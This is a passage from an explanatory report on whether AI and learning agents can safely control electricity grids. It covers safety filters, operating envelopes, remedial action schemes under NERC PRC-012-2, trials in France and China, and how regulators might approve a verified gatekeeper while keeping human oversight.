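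Li and colleagues also wanted 100 such agents to deliver an agreed total. The agents missed it by an average of 0.75 per cent of their combined power, or 1.13 per cent on separate test data. Nothing guarantees that the error will stay this small. The problem did not include the surrounding network's voltage or line limits, so the guarantee does not cover them.

A safety filter checks each action just before the device carries it out and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) cites several studies of safe learning for groups of agents, including one that uses such a filter, called a "shield". The name can mislead, because the "physics-shielding" method that Keren and colleagues describe penalises agents for unsafe choices, which does not by itself prevent them.

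| Method | What it protects | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility-enforcing layer, as in LOOP-MAC | The device | A correct, convex model of the device |
| Safety filter in the home | The device | A correct model of the device |
| Safety filter at the substation | The network | A correct network model, and every device's planned action in time |
| Operating envelopes | The network | A correct network model and forecasts, limits that are safe in every combination, and obedient devices |

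Operators could combine envelopes with feasibility-enforcing layers. The operator would prove that the envelopes are safe, each device's layer would keep the device within its envelope, and a learning agent could choose any action within that envelope. Nobody would have to verify the agents. The arrangement would fail if cooking and heating alone took a home over its limit, because no setting of the car charger would then be safe.

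### When every device follows the same price

Zhou and colleagues trained some agents only on prices, with no protection for the network. When the price peaked in the afternoon, these agents reduced demand and increased generation together. Every device stayed within its own power limits, but together they broke the network's shared voltage limit.

A cheap night tariff could cause the opposite problem. Suppose every home on the example street has an electric car and all the chargers start at midnight, when other demand is only 0.5 kW per home. The voltage falls to 207 volts, although no charger exceeds its 7 kW rating. A feasibility-enforcing layer or a filter in each home would allow this. A safe envelope would limit each car to about 2.5 kW, which would still add 17 kWh over seven hours, enough for roughly 60 miles of driving.

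Envelopes would not protect the national frequency. If 720,000 homes started charging at 2.5 kW in the same second, demand would jump by 1,800 MW, as much as the largest loss of supply that British planners allow for. Random delays of up to ten minutes would spread the increase to about 3 MW a second, which slower reserves could follow. But delays alone would not help the street, because all its cars would still be charging ten minutes later. A specification for small devices therefore needs both a limit on how fast their total demand changes and limits for each local network.

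### Why start with the harder problem

Morstyn chose this setting because the lack of rigorous safeguards was keeping industry from using learning agents at all, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*. On the transmission network, a guaranteed-safe system has to improve on optimization software that operators already trust. There is no equally established method for millions of small devices, which together could provide as much flexibility as several large power stations. The project cites an estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network costs worldwide by 2040.

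Mistakes also do less harm on a small scale. Keren and colleagues consider voltage control suitable for learning agents partly because failures are less severe than in other grid tasks. A pilot on one street can cause low voltage there without threatening the national grid, and researchers can start with a few devices. Zhou and colleagues tested groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 devices.

These are good reasons for a pilot, but they don't address the main difficulty, which is the model. GradMAP avoided that difficulty by training and testing the agents on the same network, with every home on a known phase. The plan to connect the platform to a gatekeeper also depended on work that ARIA redirected in November 2025, which may be why neither of the listed outputs includes a gatekeeper. A harder test would train the agents on an operator's records of a real street, then run them in a simulation where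 those records have some phases wrong and some solar panels missing.

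## Automatic control, human authority and regulatory approval

A controller with a valid safety proof still needs permission to act, which is the subject of the seventh premise. Operators already let automatic equipment disconnect power stations and consumers without a person approving each action, and North American rules set out how owners get such equipment approved. Those rules suit equipment whose logic stays fixed, but engineers who have tried AI controllers in Chinese control centres retrain them twice a week or even daily.

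### Automatic generation control

The relays that cut off consumers when frequency falls act in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Automatic generation control is slower, but it doesn't wait for approval either. Large grids in North America and continental Europe consist of several areas, each with its own operator, and after a loss of generation the operators need to know whose job it is to replace the missing power. Software in each area calculates the area control error every few seconds:

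ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is the number of megawatts by which the area's generators and consumers respond to a change of one hertz.

Suppose two areas share a grid. Area A has a β of 1,000 MW per hertz and area B has 4,000. A 500 MW power station fails in area A. The combined automatic response of both areas stops the fall in frequency at 0.1 Hz below normal (500/5,000). Area A supplies 100 MW of this response and area B supplies 400 MW, which flows to A as unscheduled exports.

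ACE in area A = −400 + 1,000 × (−0.1) = −500 MW

ACE in area B = +400 + 4,000 × (−0.1) = 0

Area B's software therefore does nothing, while area A's software raises the output of area A's generators by 500 MW. Staff decide in advance which generators take part and how much each may change its output, and they can switch the software off, but nobody approves each signal.

### Remedial action schemes

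A remedial action scheme detects a preset condition and then disconnects plant or consumers. Suppose a power station sends out 900 MW over two lines that can each carry 500 MW. The preventive form of the N-1 rule would limit the station to 500 MW. A scheme that cuts the station's output to 500 MW as soon as either line fails lets it produce 900 MW while both lines are working.

The North American standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, is the closest precedent for approving an AI controller. According to Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC had ruled the original version unenforceable, partly because it left blanks for regional bodies to fill in. FERC approved the current version in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). The standard, set out in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), covers a scheme's whole life.

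| When | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| Before a scheme enters service or changes its function | The owner submits the design and any supporting studies. The reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area, normally has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every problem it identifies |
| Within 120 days of the scheme acting, or failing to act | The owner helps to analyse whether it worked as designed and had any harmful effect |
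| Within six months of learning of a deficiency | The owner helps to draw up a plan to correct it |
| Every five years | Planners check that the scheme still works and does not interfere with others |
| Every six years, or twelve for schemes with limited impact | The owner helps to test it |

The standard also covers malfunctions of the scheme itself. If a single faulty component makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable and within its limits, without a cascade. If a component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the planning standard. Limited-impact schemes, whose malfunctions could not contribute to a cascade or instability, are exempt from both tests.

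A blackout in 2011 showed why interactions between automatic schemes matter. On 8 September, a 500 kV line in Arizona disconnected and its power shifted to other routes into southern California. A scheme in the Imperial Valley responded to an overload by disconnecting generators, as its designers had intended. This raised the flow on the remaining main link into San Diego, which came from the north. When the current on that link passed 8,000 amps, a second scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear station, disconnected the link. San Diego lost all its power, and about 2.7 million customers across the region lost electricity. FERC and NERC found that nobody had studied how the second scheme would affect the wider grid.

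Both schemes worked as specified, so a correct proof that their software matched its specification would not have helped. A useful proof would have had to cover the two schemes together.

### AI that advises

AI in a control room may only give advice, it may prepare actions that take effect once a person approves them, or it may act by itself within fixed bounds. NESO's bulk dispatch of batteries is an example of the second arrangement, since software chooses the instructions and an engineer sends them.

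Most AI in control rooms is still advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations at critical moments. After its own trials, PJM (2024) wrote that the technology has enormous potential but that realising it would take time.

Language models have also begun to appear. NREL, an American government laboratory, designed one for electricity grids called eGridGPT, and California ISO agreed in 2025 to try Genie, a commercial tool that analyses reports of equipment outages. Using these tools for advice is safer than giving them direct control, but their errors can still reach a verifier. If a language model misread an outage report and someone copied the mistake into the network model, the verifier would treat a disconnected line as in service. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, MISO's network model wrongly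 listed a disconnected line as in service.

The largest European effort is AI4REALNET, a €4 million research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic that runs from October 2023 to March 2027. Its partners include the French and Dutch transmission operators, RTE and TenneT. For grids it has produced AINETUS, a set of open-source components that suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections inside substations or changing generators' output. In *AINETUS*, Bessa, the project's coordinator, sets out the principle that "humans remain accountable". One component tries to predict when the AI agent is about to fail, which is similar in purpose to a runtime monitor but has no guarantee.

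The software is at an early stage. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists it as a "sandbox" project, and in early 2026 the partners planned to combine its components on a computer at RTE that April.

Switching connections costs almost nothing compared with paying generators to change their output, but the number of possible layouts is enormous. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained agents for simulated grids of 5 and 14 nodes. Removing every action that would let the loss of one line cause an automatic blackout cut the number of layouts the agents could reach on the larger grid from 390 billion to 330,000. This filter is a simple guarantee, because an agent cannot choose a removed action, however badly it has learned. It doesn't ensure that the remaining lines stay within their ratings after a loss,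 so it falls short of the full N-1 rule.

De Mol and colleagues tested the agents without human operators. They also report that most successful entries in earlier competitions acted only when the grid was already in a hazardous state, and that many simulated an action before choosing it. One reason for such precautions is that existing learning methods struggle with hard physical limits and long-term goals, according to *RL2Grid* (2025), a paper that presents test problems researchers designed with grid operators.

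### Closed-loop control without learning in France

RTE has put a new kind of automatic controller into its regional networks, which run at 63 and 90 kV. RTE's *Exploitation du système électrique* (2025) explains that for five years the company has built fewer lines for wind and solar farms, or built them later, accepting that it must sometimes stop the farms temporarily when lines are overloaded. It pays the owners for the lost value, so the approach is cheaper if RTE can cut output quickly and by no more than necessary.

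The controller, called NAZA, covers about ten substations. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes it as closed-loop and based on model predictive control. With this method, the controller uses a model of the network to choose the best actions over a short period ahead, carries out the first, then measures the result and recalculates. The method is ordinary optimization and doesn't require machine learning.

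Suppose a 40 MW wind farm pushes the flow on a line to 112 MW, above its limit of 100 MW. A traditional remedial scheme might disconnect the whole farm, whereas a controller like NAZA could reduce the farm's output by 12 MW and restore it when the flow falls.

NAZA follows targets set by a central layer that plans further ahead, and conventional protection at each substation remains as a last resort. A learning agent could replace NAZA without gaining any authority over the other layers. It would first have to outperform model predictive control, which already handles limits explicitly.

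### Learned voltage control in Jiangsu

The most detailed trial of a learning agent in a control centre comes from Jiangsu province in China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes software installed there in November 2019. Every five minutes, the software took a snapshot of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations and about 100 lines, and chose voltage settings for 12 generators. The agent was meant to keep voltages and flows within limits while reducing the power lost as heat in the lines.

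Over six weeks, the agent gave valid settings for 99.41 per cent of 7,249 snapshots, which leaves about 43 failures. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 snapshots. The agent corrected 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five. Losses fell by an average of 3.6 per cent, and each decision took less than 20 milliseconds.

These results came from power flow calculations on live data. A pilot in which an agent would directly switch equipment in a small zone was still under way. The 7,249 snapshots cover only about 60 per cent of the five-minute intervals in those weeks, and Diao and colleagues do not say what happened in the rest. Their test on held-back data is weak because they shuffled several copies of the same snapshots before splitting them into training and test sets, so the agent had probably already seen most of the test cases.

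A second study, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), used data from the same control centre. It compared trained agents with a program that tried random voltage settings until a power flow calculation showed that one worked.

| Method | Unsolved, out of 1,000 test cases | Average steps to solve a case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
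| Reinforcement learning, without randomness | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation of successful random settings | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing solved more cases than any of the trained agents. It needed about 12 tries on average, but a computer can run 12 power flow calculations on a provincial grid in far less than five minutes. Success on this task therefore depended mostly on the check, and learning mainly saved time. This is encouraging for Dalrymple's gatekeeper, which also relies on a trusted check of untrusted proposals, but it leaves the value of the AI in doubt, especially as neither study compared the agents with a modern AC optimizer.

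Later work in East China made the check part of the procedure. In *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), an AC power flow calculation tests each proposed action on the latest state of the grid before anyone carries it out. The agents worked on top of the province's existing automatic voltage control. In tests they corrected every voltage violation in at most two rounds and cut losses by about 1 per cent. The listed constraints do not include the loss of a line, so an action could pass the check and still leave the grid insecure under the N-1 rule.

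### Who is responsible

In North America, the companies registered as grid operators must keep the grid secure and reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. NERC penalizes these companies, not their software suppliers, for breaking its standards. A company that let an AI system dispatch the grid would therefore remain fully liable, even though it would give up part of its control. The staff who give the instructions must hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination and keep through further training, and no equivalent certificate exists for AI systems.

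The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The maker must manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can override or stop it. The maker must also help those people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

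It is unclear which parts of a guaranteed-safe system the category covers. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A grid needs dispatch to function, so an AI dispatcher might not qualify, but an AI monitor that blocked dangerous instructions would. A verifier made of conventional software would probably not count as AI.

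In Great Britain, Ofgem issued guidance in 2025 on the ethical use of AI. It recommends good practice in governance and risk management but creates no new licence duties, and companies remain responsible under existing rules.

### Relying on a system that is nearly always right

Laws that require human oversight rely on people noticing when a machine is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People without an automated aid missed 3 per cent of certain events, while people with a usually reliable aid missed 41 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to report them. In a 2010 review of such research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them.

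The participants in Skitka's experiment were students, so the percentages may not apply to control-room staff. But FirstEnergy's operators made the same kind of mistake in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. A formal proof could make the problem worse, since an operator has more reason to trust a proved action than an ordinary recommendation.

Requiring a person to approve each balancing action would not provide a meaningful check. In June 2026, NESO took more than four actions a minute, which would give one person approving them all about 13 seconds for each. Nobody can check a power flow calculation in that time, so the approval would be a formality.

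People sometimes have good grounds to override software, as a member of MISO's staff did in the JP Morgan case, because they can know things the model leaves out. A phone call from a neighbouring control room or smoke at a substation can justify rejecting even an action that has been proved safe, because it casts doubt on the proof's assumptions.

A gatekeeper could help by displaying the assumptions that matter most to each decision and when each was last confirmed. A message such as "This dispatch is safe if the line from A to B is in service, last confirmed 40 minutes ago" gives an operator something to check, which a green light does not. The operator would also need another action to take. If the gatekeeper kept a second proved plan that did not depend on the doubtful line, the operator could choose it without calculating anything.

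### Could a regulator approve a guaranteed-safe controller?

Owners already submit mathematical evidence under PRC-012. They summarize studies showing that a scheme meets its objectives and list the conditions and contingencies studied. A proof could serve the same purpose and cover a range of conditions, whereas a study simulates selected cases. Reviewers could then spend their four months on the model and the specification.

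However, the reviewers approve a particular design. A change to a scheme's logic, other than correcting an error, requires a new review. An AI model retrained every day would go through about 120 versions during a four-month review. Freezing the model would avoid this, but the engineers in China retrained theirs to keep up with changes in the grid.

With a gatekeeper, the regulator could approve the verifier, the specification and the fallback, and let the AI model change without a new approval. The standard makes a similar distinction. The owner of a scheme that operates when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW may lower that threshold to 450 MW without a new approval, but needs one if someone connects a third line that the scheme also has to monitor. The EU's AI Act also lets a system keep learning without a new assessment if its maker specified the changes in advance.

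The world model would still change whenever the grid did. Under a rule like PRC-012's, updating a line's rating might not need approval, but adding a new type of inverter probably would. Britain's frequency risk report took more than a year to get approval, which suggests that regulators would need a much faster procedure for such updates.

The requirement that a grid survive a control scheme's mistakes may restrict an AI controller more than any question about proofs. A battery that switches from full export to full import changes the balance by twice its rating. If one software fault could do this to every battery under the controller, 900 MW of batteries could change the balance by 1,800 MW, the largest loss of supply that British planners allow for. A controller with authority over more than 900 MW of batteries would need a separate, simpler device to limit how fast their total output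 could change.

Small controllers could avoid much of this difficulty. In western North America, a scheme could be classed as local only if its failure to operate would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of demand and less than 1,000 MW of generation. Under NERC's standard, schemes in that class counted as having limited impact. An AI controller for about ten substations, like NAZA, might qualify, and its owner could collect years of operating records before asking for more authority. The seventh premise is plausible for a controller of that size with a fixed verifier. To approve automatic dispatch for a whole country, a regulator would also have to accept a world model that changes every week, and no existing approval procedure was designed for that.
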